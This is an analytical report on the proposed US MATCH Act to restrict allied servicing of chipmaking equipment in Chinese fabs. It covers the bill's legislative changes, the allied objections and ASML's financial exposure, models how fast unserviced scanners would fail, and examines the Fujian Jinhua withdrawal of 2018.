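| **If agencies certify nothing** | New controls have no trigger | New controls apply |
| **Expiry** | None | After five years |

Dropping Huawei's name has a limited effect, because any Huawei-linked fab that makes advanced chips is still covered for making them. The change would help fabs that make only older chips and fabs whose output the US government cannot establish. The concession on cryogenic etching is also limited. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* notes that US rules already restrict those machines when they are going to advanced-node fabs, and that the restrictions on immersion scanners survived in full. It also says that the 150 days and all five company names survived, but the substitute has 240 days and leaves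 out Huawei and Hua Hong.

The House version is tougher than the Senate's in one respect, because its controls apply unless officials certify that every supplier country has complied. Under the Senate's approach, controls apply only if officials certify that diplomacy has failed, so a reluctant administration could avoid them by declining to certify. ChinaTalk says the two versions differ only in tone, which is hard to reconcile with this difference or with the change to servicing.

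In June Baumgartner offered the bill again as an amendment to the House defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the 240 days, the licence requirement and the five-year expiry. But officials would have to consult allies when choosing which machines to list, and the commerce secretary would no longer need the formal agreement of the secretaries of state, defence and energy to extend the deadline.

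### From a ban to a licence requirement

The bill's servicing clause has always been a licence requirement, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a draft from late March, paired it with a "licensing policy of denial", under which officials would refuse applications. The April substitute and the June amendment both remove that policy for servicing. Press accounts describe the clause as having softened from a ban to a licence requirement.

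One passage leaves some doubt about how far the change goes. The agencies must certify each year that applications to export to covered fabs face a presumption of denial, and that applications to service machines there "are reviewed under the same standard". This could mean that servicing faces a presumption of denial after all, or only that American and allied officials must treat servicing applications alike. The Senate bill is clearer because it requires a policy of denial for both exports and servicing.

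If officials do have a free choice, a licence requirement gives them options that a ban does not. They could let ASML repair a scanner at a SMIC fab that makes older chips and refuse the same job at an advanced one. They could allow worn parts to be restored to their original specification but forbid any improvement, as the Dutch reportedly do, or approve only work that prevents accidents. They could grant permission for a year, require service reports and withdraw permission later. Officials would also learn from the applications which fabs were having trouble with which machines. Under a ban, the engineers would leave and the government would lose this information.

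A licence requirement can do damage even when officials approve most applications, because a repair that waits six weeks for permission may do little for a fab with a stopped scanner. The damage would depend largely on whether one licence covered a year of routine work, as Dutch licences probably do, or a single visit.

More importantly, the House text relaxes the rule for servicing but not for goods, including spare parts. Allies would have to apply a presumption of denial to exports of applicable items to covered fabs. If allies did not, Commerce would have to prohibit those exports. A replacement laser module is an applicable item, so ASML could get permission to send an engineer to SMIC but be unable to supply the module the engineer was sent to install. Calibration, diagnosis and advice could continue under licence, but repairs would depend on parts already in China unless officials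 read "servicing" to include the necessary parts. For a fab, a servicing licence that excluded parts would be closer to a ban than the word "softened" suggests.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The defence bill attracts sponsors of other measures because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own by October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Negotiators then had to agree on one text.

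For months, it was uncertain whether the final law would include the MATCH Act. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the bill, along with two others on the sale and tracking of AI chips. Three conservative groups, including Heritage Action, wrote to the House leadership to demand that the law include all three.

The Senate Banking Committee is responsible for the Senate bill. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three export-control bills in the defence bill and needed only Scott's approval. They expected to release the text within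 days.

Both chambers still have to vote on that text, and President Trump has to sign it or Congress has to override his veto. The June wording is the best available guide to its contents, but negotiators may have tightened or loosened the servicing clause since then.

### The case for equal treatment

The sponsors first argue that the current situation is unfair to American companies, which have lost service work of a kind that their Japanese and Dutch competitors have kept. Pete Ricketts, the Nebraska Republican who leads the Senate bill, says it "puts American companies last". This disparity also makes the American rules less effective, because a Chinese fab that loses Lam's engineers has a reason to buy its next etching machine from Tokyo Electron.

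ChinaTalk says that allied companies get up to 25% of their revenue from servicing machines in China. That cannot be right for ASML, which gets about 30% of its revenue from servicing and upgrades worldwide. If China accounted for 25 of those 30 points, only about 5 would be left for Taiwan, South Korea and all other markets. The complaint about unequal treatment is sound even without the 25% figure.

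The second argument is that allied servicing undermines controls that allies have already accepted, since ASML can maintain scanners in China that it is no longer allowed to sell there. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, says ending this servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these machines and parts China would probably be unable to make its own chips for years. Neither offers engineering evidence for these timescales.

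Some supporters also see the threat of extraterritorial controls as a way to get an agreement with allies. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, endorsed the Senate bill because it puts partnership first and extraterritorial controls second. Allies have faced similar threats before, notably one reported in 2024, but servicing continued and Washington did not act. A deadline in law would be harder for them to wait out.

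### Objections from The Hague and Brussels

The Dutch government mainly objects to the American claim of authority over Dutch companies. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government told Politico the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) describes this as a formal rejection on grounds of sovereignty and economic risk. Earlier in the year, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, wrote to parliament that each country should be responsible for its own export controls, according to a reader comment on ChinaTalk's article that summarizes his letters.

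In late November, Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). He also argued that the bill would damage American interests.

The Dutch government has its own export controls and could in principle end servicing tomorrow by refusing licences, but it objects to Washington making that decision. That leaves room for a settlement in which The Hague tightens its own licensing and presents the result as Dutch policy. The bill allows for this by accepting allied controls that have the same practical effect.

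Ministers from other EU countries have joined the protest. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said allies should agree on export controls through consultation rather than have one side impose them, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese article based on foreign press reports. The article also quotes a senior European official as saying that when the EU complained, the White House replied only that the initiative came from Congress.

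Japan would face the same deadline, and the pressure would fall on Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon. Tokyo Electron's exposure differs from ASML's because Chinese etching and deposition machines are much closer to the standard of foreign ones than Chinese scanners are. It therefore risks losing customers permanently to local rivals as well as losing service income. But Tokyo Electron also competes directly with the American firms already barred from this servicing, which makes the sponsors' fairness argument harder for Japan to answer than for the Netherlands. Chipmaking equipment is Japan's second-largest export to China and the Netherlands' largest, according to a statement by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations that the Senate sponsors published.

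### What ASML could lose

Reports give three figures for ASML's exposure:

- China will account for roughly 20% of the company's revenue in 2026.
- Up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).
- JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls would take 10% off ASML's expected revenue for 2028, as 葉 reports.

The first two figures probably describe the same thing. ASML's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was €9.3 billion, or about €37 billion a year at that rate. Twenty percent of that is €7.4 billion, or $8.6 billion at $1.15 to the euro. The $9 billion figure therefore looks like ASML's entire annual business in China, including dry scanners for older chips. The bill would leave much of that business alone.

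JPMorgan's estimate is more useful because it measures the change the controls would cause. If China would otherwise still account for about 20% of ASML's sales in 2028, the estimate implies that ASML would lose half of its Chinese business. If China's share would have fallen below 20% anyway, ASML would lose more than half of what remained.

Servicing could account for much of that loss. If China's share of ASML's income from servicing and upgrades matches its 20% share of total sales, ASML earns about €560 million a quarter from this work in China, or 6% of its revenue. Using China's lower share of sales in the second quarter, about 14%, the figure would be 4% of revenue. A compromise that ended servicing in advanced-node fabs but still allowed sales to older ones would cost ASML less than that, because the company also services machines in older fabs.

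### How Beijing might respond

The IO+ article, which draws on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, says ASML risks being caught between the United States and China. Obeying Washington would mean abandoning Chinese customers who have paid for machines and expect support, and Beijing could punish a company or its home country for that. ChinaTalk notes that China has retaliated quickly against earlier American trade measures and says it could respond by restricting rare earths, the metals used in magnets and precision equipment. Such restrictions would hurt European and Japanese manufacturers as well as American ones.

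ChinaTalk also argues that the reaction might be milder because, if Congress imposes the controls, Trump can tell Xi Jinping that he has no power to remove them. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary and lead economic negotiator with China, has thanked Congress for giving him this kind of cover with another bill. Congress set precedents with the Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, which limited trade with the Soviet Union while the administration was seeking better relations, and the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979.

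The argument is weaker for the softened bill. If officials can approve servicing licences, Beijing has a strong reason to press the administration to approve them, and Trump could no longer say that he had no power to decide.

### Whether Washington could enforce it

In 1982 Ronald Reagan's administration tried to stop construction of a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe by ordering American companies and their European subsidiaries, with little consultation, to halt work on it. European governments shared some of Reagan's anger over events in Poland but rejected his authority over companies on their soil and told those companies to resume work. Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later.

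ChinaTalk gives several reasons to expect a different outcome now. The Netherlands and Japan have been negotiating with Washington for years, so the demand would not surprise them. They have already tolerated Washington's use of the FDPR to stop smuggling of restricted machines through third countries. European leaders saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply, while servicing in China is mainly a commercial interest of a few firms.

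The third point understates the Dutch interest, given ASML's importance to the Dutch economy. A bigger difference is that ASML depends on American parts, including Cymer's lasers. Although the Dutch government can order ASML to honour its Chinese contracts, it cannot make Cymer supply the lasers.

The harshest penalties are less credible. ChinaTalk lists fines, seizure of assets and a complete cut-off from American technology. A cut-off would hurt America's own chip supply, because it would stop ASML from building the EUV machines on which TSMC and other makers of American-designed AI chips rely. Fines and limits on particular components are more plausible. To prepare for these, the House text requires Commerce to write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers about their obligations and the penalties, so that none could later claim not to have known.

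Enforcement would also be uneven, because American officials can trace a laser more easily than advice an engineer in Shanghai gives over the phone. Some of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's locally hired engineers could go on doing the same work for a Chinese employer. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce no more than the minimum, which is plausible given the White House's opposition to the bill.

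Chiu argues that the US government does not need to wait for Congress, because existing export rules let it respond to servicing by allied firms. He has a good legal case, since Commerce created the Dutch and Japanese exemption by regulation and can remove it the same way. The House bill itself directs Commerce to "clarify" General Prohibition 10, an existing rule against servicing items that someone has exported or used illegally. On its own, that rule would have limited reach, because ASML sold most of its scanners in China lawfully. For those machines, Commerce would have to show that a later transfer, alteration or use had broken American rules.

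Commerce has the power to stop allied servicing but has not used it. The exemption has been in place since December 2024, and the chip controls of November 2026 did not change the rules on servicing. The bill would add a duty to act and a deadline, neither of which is in existing law. But if the final text leaves the licensing policy open, the same officials who have so far chosen not to stop allied servicing would decide which license applications to approve.

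## Engineering estimates of how fast unserviced machines would fail

Forecasts of how long Chinese fabs could run ASML's scanners without its help range from a few months to a few years, and few include engineering evidence. Manufacturers' technical papers allow a better estimate, at least for the laser, which needs major new parts roughly once a year. Most other parts either fail rarely and without warning, or drift in ways that spoil chips while the machine keeps running. Without support, the number of working scanners would therefore probably fall over several years, and fabs would lose the ability to do their most demanding work first.

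### What wears out in a scanner

ASML designs and assembles its scanners but buys about 80% of the materials from outside suppliers, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. Raaijmakers (2021), in Bits&Chips, names the main suppliers for the NXT:2050i, one of the company's best immersion scanners, as the Dutch firms VDL and AAE, the German firms Berliner Glas and Zeiss, and the Japanese firm Kyocera. The parts these firms supply age in different ways.

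| Part | Makers | How it ages | First effect of neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Laser** | Cymer, Gigaphoton | Electrodes erode, optics degrade and the gas picks up impurities | Weaker or less stable light, then a stop |
| **Immersion hood** | AAE | Surfaces wear | Defects on wafers |
| **Wafer stage and table** | VDL, Kyocera, Berliner Glas | The table wears and collects dirt | Poorer focus and overlay |
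| **Lens** | Zeiss | It warms up in use and its settings drift | Poorer focus and overlay |
| **Sensors** | ASML and suppliers | Readings drift, and some sensors fail | Poorer overlay, or a stop |
| **Electronics** | Many suppliers | Boards and power supplies fail at random | A stop |
| **Control software** | ASML | It does not wear | None, until a key expires or the hardware changes |

### The laser

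The light in an immersion scanner comes from a gas laser that fires up to about 6,000 pulses a second. Each pulse comes from an electrical discharge between two electrodes in a chamber of neon, argon and fluorine. The discharges slowly erode the electrodes and contaminate the gas, and the ultraviolet light damages the optics. Engineers therefore measure the life of laser parts in billions of pulses.

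Cymer (2017) said that its immersion lasers had needed servicing every 30 billion pulses, which busy fabs reached in seven to eight months, at about 4 billion pulses a month. A redesigned chamber and tougher optics raised the interval to 40 billion pulses, or about ten months at the same rate. Cymer (2020) announced a chamber that let busy fabs run for about a year between scheduled services. The company also offered it for immersion lasers already in use, so a scanner's age does not determine how often its laser needs servicing.

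Gigaphoton, Cymer's Japanese competitor, publishes lifetimes for individual parts. *Next generation ArF lightsource "T65A" for cutting-edge immersion lithography* (Oga, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2019) reported that new electrodes had extended the life of the chamber from 60 to 80 billion pulses. It also reported that the life of the line-narrowing module, which restricts the light to a very narrow band of wavelengths, had risen from 60 to 110 billion pulses. At 4 billion pulses a month, the chamber would last 20 months and the module a little over two years. Gigaphoton's *Contributing to sustainability delivers maximizing availability by the latest light source* (2023) describes newer lasers whose consumable parts last 20% longer. Fabs that run their scanners harder than the busy fabs of 2017 would wear out these parts sooner.

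The schedules also include some margin. Cymer upgraded more than 400 lasers within a year and found that most ran past their target interval. Manufacturers replace parts early because a planned stop costs a fab less than a sudden one, and Cymer changes several parts in one visit for the same reason. A fab with few spares could instead run each part until the laser could no longer deliver enough light, and accept more frequent stops.

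Print quality would probably suffer before that point. A lens focuses different wavelengths at slightly different distances, so the image blurs if ageing optics let the laser's band of wavelengths widen. The fab could still use the laser for layers with coarser features.

Gas is a smaller problem. Older Cymer lasers needed a refill about every billion pulses, or roughly once a week at the same rate. After a period of limited neon supply, Laser Focus World's *Cymer second-generation lithography lasers reduce neon consumption* (2015) reported that new gas controls should cut neon use by up to 75%. Fabs can buy these gases from industrial suppliers, so losing ASML's engineers would not by itself interrupt deliveries.

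The laser chamber has the most predictable replacement deadline of any part in the machine. If each laser needs a new chamber once a year, replacement dates are spread evenly, and owners have no spares, half the lasers would be overdue within six months of a cutoff and all of them within a year. One spare chamber per machine would delay this by a year. A Chinese-made chamber or laser that worked well enough would remove the deadline.

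### The water, the stage and the lens

The immersion hood supplies water beneath the lens and removes it while the wafer moves underneath at high speed. *Contact line Dynamics in Immersion Lithography* (2015), by the ASML engineers ten Kate, Riepen and Donders, explains that when the edge of the water becomes unstable, small droplets escape on one side, and on the other the water can trap bubbles, which cause defects in the printed pattern. A worn hood would therefore probably reduce yield well before it stopped the scanner. The fab might be able to compensate by moving the wafer more slowly, which would reduce throughput.

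Wear elsewhere in the scanner can also cause defects. In the patent application *Method To Reduce Mechanical Wear Of Immersion Lithography Apparatus*, Patel proposes coating the parts with thin layers of very hard materials such as diamond or silicon carbide. Service lives are much harder to find for hoods than for lasers, so any figure for how long a hood would last without ASML is a guess.

The wafer table holds the wafer flat on many tiny raised points. These points wear as wafers are loaded and removed, and a particle on one can push part of the wafer out of focus. Cleaning the table does not always require a foreign engineer. According to Nikon's *NSR Maintenance Streamlined With New WT Cleaning System*, cleaning a contaminated table by hand took up to two hours, and an automatic cleaner later did the job without removing the wafer holder. Replacing a worn table is harder because the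 new one must be extremely flat and the scanner must be calibrated to its shape.

Lenses and sensors mostly drift out of calibration rather than break. Before each exposure, an NXT:2050i measures the height of the wafer's surface and the position of up to 55 marks on it, then adjusts accordingly. Some of the periodic calibration with test wafers can also be automatic. *Lithographic Apparatus and Device Manufacturing Method*, another patent application, describes a scanner that uses the results to correct its own drift. As long as the sensors and software work, much of this correction can continue without ASML. If a lens is damaged, however, only a few companies could make another.

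Drift would hurt advanced chips first. Raaijmakers reports that ASML's immersion scanners had an overlay error of 3 nanometres in 2010, compared with 1.4 nanometres for the NXT:2000i. An NXT:2000i that drifted back to 3 nanometres would still be as accurate as a new machine from 2010. The fab could use it for less critical layers and save its best scanners for multi-patterning. Bart Paarhuis of ASML told the magazine's conference that engineers could easily make a scanner faster by cutting the time it spends on measurements, but overlay and focus would get worse. A fab with drifting machines could perhaps do the reverse, running them more slowly to allow more time for measurements.

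### Electronics and the supply of spares

A scanner usually stops at once when a circuit board, power supply or motor drive fails. Each part seldom fails, but a scanner has a great many parts. If a machine had 1,000 essential parts and each failed on average once in 1,000 years, the machine would break down about once a year.

ASML's system for replacing these parts is designed to work quickly. ASML's job advertisement *Demand & Allocation Lead* mentions thousands of different spare parts. It also mentions contracts that limit waiting for parts and tools to as little as 20 minutes per machine per week, or 0.2% of the time. A machine that broke down once a year and waited a month for a part would lose about 8% of the year. Delays like this would hurt Chinese fabs even if they eventually found every part they needed.

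According to *Closing the Gap* (Stip, Aerts and van Houtum, 2022), ASML keeps spare parts in warehouses near its customers and refills them from two global warehouses, which takes between 6 and 29 days depending on the part. If a part is out of stock nearby, ASML looks in other warehouses and, as a last resort, takes one from its own factories. In the paper's simulation of this network, local stocks fell steeply in the first few weeks, before replacements began to arrive. This suggests that the stock in ASML's Chinese warehouses would last only weeks or months after a cut-off, even if fabs could get it. A fab that wanted several years' supply would have to build up its own stock.

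A chipmaker can need up to 27 days to recover from a 24-hour stop, and downtime costs an average of €72,000 an hour, according to earlier work cited in *Component Redesigns and the Impact of Their Implementation Policy* (Neefs, Lamghari-Idrissi and colleagues, 2023). *Increasing Chip Availability Through a New After-Sales Service Supply Concept at ASML* (2022) reports that better planning of parts and tools cut the number of extremely long stoppages by 20%, saving the chip industry an estimated €1.5 billion a year. Rare, long stoppages were therefore a serious problem even for customers with full support.

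Fixing hard faults also takes people who have seen them before. A member of an ASML team in Arizona says his colleagues solve about 95% of problems locally and turn to the company's regional network for the rest. They work on EUV machines, which are newer and more complex than immersion scanners, so the share may be higher for those scanners. But the team members are ASML's own engineers, who have its data, parts and records of earlier faults, so the 95% figure does not show how many problems a Chinese fab could solve without ASML's help.

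### What happens without software updates

A scanner that stops receiving updates keeps running its existing software, bugs included, but misses improvements. CDRinfo, for example, describes software for a Cymer laser that made the light source more predictable and increased its availability. ASML also uses software to correct errors that would be difficult to remove from the hardware. The thin foil that protects a mask from dust bends as the mask moves, which can shift the printed pattern by 0.5 to 1 nanometre. ASML's engineers wrote a model that predicts the bending and reduces the remaining error to 0.1 or 0.2 nanometres. A scanner without such a correction would print no worse than before, but it would fall behind newer machines.

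An expired licence key is more serious, because the function it controls may stop working even though nothing has broken. Losing a program that analyses defects would slow engineers' work, whereas losing one that the scanner needs for calibration could stop production. ASML does not publish a list of functions that depend on renewable keys, so outsiders cannot tell how many Chinese scanners would stop if the keys were not renewed.

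Locked diagnostic tools cause trouble only when a machine develops a fault. A scanner may report a problem with its stage, for example, but the data that would identify the bad sensor may require the manufacturer's password. Engineers would then have to swap parts until the fault disappeared, which wastes time and scarce spares.

A new circuit board can raise a similar problem, because it may not work without particular software, authorisation from the manufacturer and a record of the machine's calibration. A newer version of the board may also need newer software than the scanner has. A board from another scanner of the same model and software version would avoid that mismatch, but might still need the authorisation and calibration record. Old software would therefore generally become a greater disadvantage as more parts failed and needed replacing.

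### Etching and deposition machines

Etching and deposition machines use up parts much faster than scanners do. The plasma that cuts patterns into a wafer also wears away the rings, plates and linings around it, and fabs may have to replace some of these within weeks or months. Deposition machines coat their own chambers as well as the wafer, and the build-up can flake off if nobody removes it. Yield tends to fall before the machine stops, because worn parts shed particles or change the result near the wafer's edge.

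A stock of chamber parts would not last long, but they are comparatively easy to copy. Many are shaped pieces of silicon, quartz or ceramic that a good workshop can measure and reproduce. ChinaTalk says unauthorised parts suppliers are common in the chip industry and that leaked designs help them. It also says a ban could push fabs towards Chinese machines, though these may be slower and local toolmakers could not quickly build enough to replace all of Tokyo Electron's machines.

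Power generators, gas-flow controllers, vacuum pumps and control boards are harder to copy than rings and linings, but they fail less often. A service ban would probably cause an early shortage of consumable parts for these machines, followed by a partial recovery as Chinese suppliers caught up. Scanners might fare better than these machines in the first months but worse in later years.

### A model of 100 scanners

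A simple calculation shows how failures, spares and stripped machines combine. It borrows its outline from Neefs and colleagues, who modelled a fleet in which parts fail independently and the manufacturer replaces them from stock. In their model ASML can repair failed parts and buy new ones. Here neither is possible. They scaled the ASML data in their case study so that readers cannot recover the real values, so the numbers below are illustrative:

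- There are 100 identical machines, and their owners share parts freely.
- Each working machine has one failure a year that needs a foreign part nobody in China can supply or repair.
- The owners start with 100 suitable spare parts.
- Once the spares are gone, each machine that the owners give up yields enough parts for three repairs.
- A working machine is available 90% of the time.

The last figure allows for slower repairs. Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end* reports that ASML is aiming for 90% availability, and later 93%, on its newest and least mature EUV machines. Older designs with full support should have higher availability.

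One hundred machines with one failure each use up 100 spares in the first year. After that, the owners can repair three machines out of every four that fail, and they strip the fourth. The number still working after t years, once the spares have run out, is:

N(t) = 100 × e^(−λ(t − T) / (1 + c))

Here λ is the number of failures per machine per year, T is how long the spares last (the number of spares divided by 100λ), and c is the number of repairs each stripped machine makes possible. After three years, the exponent is −1 × 2/4, or −0.5, which leaves 61 machines. Multiplying by 90% gives a fleet availability of 55%.

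| Assumption changed | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 90% | 55% | 33% |
| **Half as many failures** | 90% | 79% | 62% |
| **Twice as many failures** | 70% | 26% | 9% |
| **Half the spares** | 79% | 48% | 29% |
| **Twice the spares** | 90% | 70% | 43% |
| **Half as many repairs per stripped machine** | 90% | 40% | 18% |
| **Twice as many repairs per stripped machine** | 90% | 68% | 51% |
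| **No stripping** | 90% | 12% | 2% |

The failure rate affects the five-year result most. Halving or doubling it moves the result between 62% and 9%, compared with 51% and 18% for stripping and 43% and 29% for spares. This is because more failures use up the spares sooner and then remove machines faster. Doubling the stock of spares only delays the decline by one year.

The rate counts only failures that need a foreign part, so Chinese engineers can reduce it without making the scanners more reliable. If they learn to repair a board or obtain a usable laser chamber, failures of that part no longer count. Estimates of how long the fleet would last are therefore mostly estimates of how quickly Chinese firms could replace particular parts.

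Stripping machines for parts works best when many different parts fail at random, because one broken scanner can then supply a sensor, a pump and a circuit board to three others. It does little to replace worn laser chambers, because the chamber in a stripped machine is on average half worn out. ASML also harvests parts. An article in Mikroniek (2023) describes a design rule requiring engineers to have a way to convert or harvest older hardware that would otherwise go to waste. ASML has workshops and calibration equipment for this, which a Chinese fab would have to find or build.

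Several of the model's assumptions are too generous to the Chinese fabs. SMIC and CXMT may not want to share parts. A stock of 100 spares will contain too many of some parts and too few of others. Without planned maintenance, the failure rate may rise with time. The model also counts a scanner as available even when its overlay has become too poor for 7-nanometre work.

Other considerations suggest a slower decline. *The Waferstepper Challenge* (Muller, 2025), a set of engineering slides, shows the time between failures rising over the first two years after a new type of machine arrives. The NXT:1980 family, which makes up much of the Chinese fleet, should be past its early faults, since ASML announced it in 2015. Fabs could also take parts from scanners that make cheap chips to keep their advanced lines running. If AI chips needed only 30 of the 100 machines, the central case would leave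 enough working scanners for them after five years, provided the scanners' overlay accuracy held up.

### What the published forecasts assume

CNAS forecasts that unserviced machines would degrade significantly within a year, based on a single expert's figure of six months between maintenance visits. The American Enterprise Institute gives the same interval but cites only CNAS for it, so it is not independent evidence.

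Six months is a believable service interval, close to the seven or eight months that Cymer gave for its older lasers, though the newer chambers go about a year. But the interval is the manufacturer's preferred schedule, not a measure of how long the machine could run without service. In the model, availability falls to 70% after one year if a fab starts with no spares, which most fab managers would call significant degradation, but stays at 90% if it starts with a year's supply. The CNAS forecast is therefore reasonable for fabs that have not prepared. Chinese fabs have had public warning since at least August 2024, and the MATCH Act would give them several more months.

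CNAS also expects a shortage of high-end lithography engineers. China has a limited number of them, and without ASML's help they would have to choose between keeping old machines running and developing new ones. This would slow repairs even where parts were available, but CNAS does not estimate how many engineers either job would need.

ChinaTalk reports a much stronger forecast from some unnamed experts, who expect all these machines to be inoperable within a year, but it does not give their reasoning. For the model's availability to fall below 10% in a year with no spares, each machine would need to have about nine failures a year that only a foreign part could fix, assuming fabs strip some machines to repair others. Without stripping, slightly more than two would be enough. Laser failures are a more plausible cause of the same result, since every laser chamber would be due for replacement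 within about a year. But fabs would need to have no stored chambers and no other supplier, and worn chambers would need to fail soon after their due date.

ChinaTalk is also sceptical. It expects fabs to hire the Chinese engineers who already do most of the servicing, and thinks replacement parts would be the greater difficulty, though it doubts that anyone knows how that would turn out. If ASML's scanners became inoperable, it says, advanced chipmaking in China might end for some years.

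Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* gave the shortest forecast in 2024. It said that without maintenance and new parts the machines might become inoperable by 2025, only months after ASML's licences were expected to end. ASML kept servicing them, so the prediction was not tested. FDD Action's unsupported estimate of a few years is closest to the model's central case.

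None of these forecasts defines "degraded" or "inoperable". A scanner with an overlay error of 3 nanometres could be useless for the critical layers of an AI processor but still print car chips for a decade. People who predict failure within a year may disagree with those who expect machines to last much longer partly because they have different chips in mind.

### Old machines that still run

ASML's records show that scanners can last for decades. Powers (2023) reports in *Revitalization through refurbishment*, an article on the company's website, that about 95% of ASML's PAS 5500 machines, or some 1,800, are still in use. About 95% of all the lithography machines ASML has sold over 30 years are also still in use. If 1,800 is 95% of the total, customers have retired about 95 PAS 5500s.

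The article credits refurbishment for this, but ordinary repairs and spare parts seem to matter more, because ASML refurbishes only 20 to 25 PAS machines in a typical year. At that rate, refurbishing all 1,800 would take at least 70 years. The company also supplies refurbished parts and buys back outdated machines to reuse their modules, which lets it avoid redesigning parts that are 20 or 30 years old.

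The PAS 5500 record is good evidence that the frame, stage and lens of a well-kept scanner do not wear out after a few years. Supporters of a servicing ban can also fairly cite it, because it shows how long China could use its immersion scanners if ASML continued to help. It is much weaker evidence about machines without support. The 95% figure counts all machines still in use, whatever they now print, and many PAS 5500s make chips with large features, for which a few nanometres of drift hardly matter. Their owners can also buy parts from a manufacturer that wants to keep them as customers. Evidence of how scanners and other chipmaking machines fare without that help has to come from fabs whose suppliers have left.

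## Cases in which suppliers withdrew their support

Foreign toolmakers have twice pulled their engineers out of Chinese fabs on a large scale. In 2018 American and Dutch engineers left Fujian Jinhua, a memory maker that was months away from full production, and the fab closed for more than three years. In October 2022 American engineers left China's advanced-node fabs, whose owners have since expanded. ASML went on servicing lithography scanners in those fabs, so neither withdrawal is a direct test of a ban on servicing them.

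### Fujian Jinhua in 2018

Jinhua started up in February 2016 with state money. It agreed to pay for a fab and its machines, while United Microelectronics (UMC), a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, developed a process for making 32-nanometre DRAM. The fab was meant to process 60,000 wafers a month from 2018, according to *长鑫“同辈”，福建晋华的命运令人唏嘘* (2026), published on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. By October 2018 Jinhua had about 1,000 employees and a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018). Engineers from ASML and KLA worked on the fab floor, advising Jinhua's staff on the machines.

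The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) put Jinhua on the Entity List from 30 October. Officials would, by default, refuse licences to supply it. The department argued that Jinhua's new capacity, probably built on American technology, threatened the American companies that supply memory chips for military systems. One of those companies, Micron, had already accused Jinhua and UMC of stealing its trade secrets.

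Applied Materials' staff left on the day of the announcement. KLA and Lam Research recalled their engineers, and ASML pulled out within days, abandoning work on a second production line. 虎嗅网 adds that American suppliers held back machines Jinhua had already ordered and cut off telephone and email contact. IBM, which supplied the production management software, also stopped taking calls. UMC suspended its development work on 31 October.

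Jinhua still had its machines, its state funding and some Chinese suppliers. Naura, a Beijing toolmaker, kept shipping equipment, and Jinhua's managers looked for more in Japan and South Korea. But by early 2019 more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent were back in Taiwan. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*, citing the Financial Times, reported that production would halt by March because imported materials were running out. Wang's (2019) *UMC posts first loss in decade* reported that UMC had also idled the equipment it used for the project at its own fab in Tainan. Later reports call the Jinhua fab "shuttered", so production evidently did halt, though the exact date is uncertain.

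Jinhua lacked a finished manufacturing process, the people who were developing it and the materials to run it. Worn-out machines are unlikely to have caused the halt, because the machines were new and the engineers had left only about five months earlier. Even in a busy fab, a scanner's laser usually runs for longer than that between major services. The closure is good evidence that a fab depends on outsiders for nearly everything while it is being set up, but it is weak evidence of how long an installed machine lasts without its maker.

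### Jinhua's recovery

The first signs of a restart came in November 2022, when Nikkei Asia reported that Huawei engineers were arriving at Jinhua. According to Lu, in *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*, they were there to help Jinhua resume production and convert the fab to make logic chips for Huawei. A month later, *Huawei leading China chip dream revival* (Manners, 2022) cited another Nikkei report that construction had resumed.

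Jinhua eventually went back to making memory chips. By January 2025 it was producing small batches of low-grade DRAM for consumer electronics with Huawei's support, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Memory Makers, Led by CXMT, Advance in the DRAM Market* (2025). The best evidence of its return comes from TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how companies made them. Its *JHICC CA4S8G16V 25nm 8Gb DDR4 DRAM Array Process Analysis* (2025) describes an 8-gigabit memory chip that Jinhua built on a 25-nanometre process.

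Jinhua's current scale is less certain. 虎嗅网 puts its capacity at 40,000 wafers a month in August 2026, with 60,000 planned by the end of the year, but gives no source. The headline of an early 2026 article from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT only one to achieve mass production*, suggests that Jinhua was not yet mass-producing DRAM. Going from small batches to 40,000 wafers a month in about a year and a half would be fast for a company under American sanctions, so 40,000 is best read as an upper limit. Even if the figure is right, Jinhua will reach its original target eight years late.

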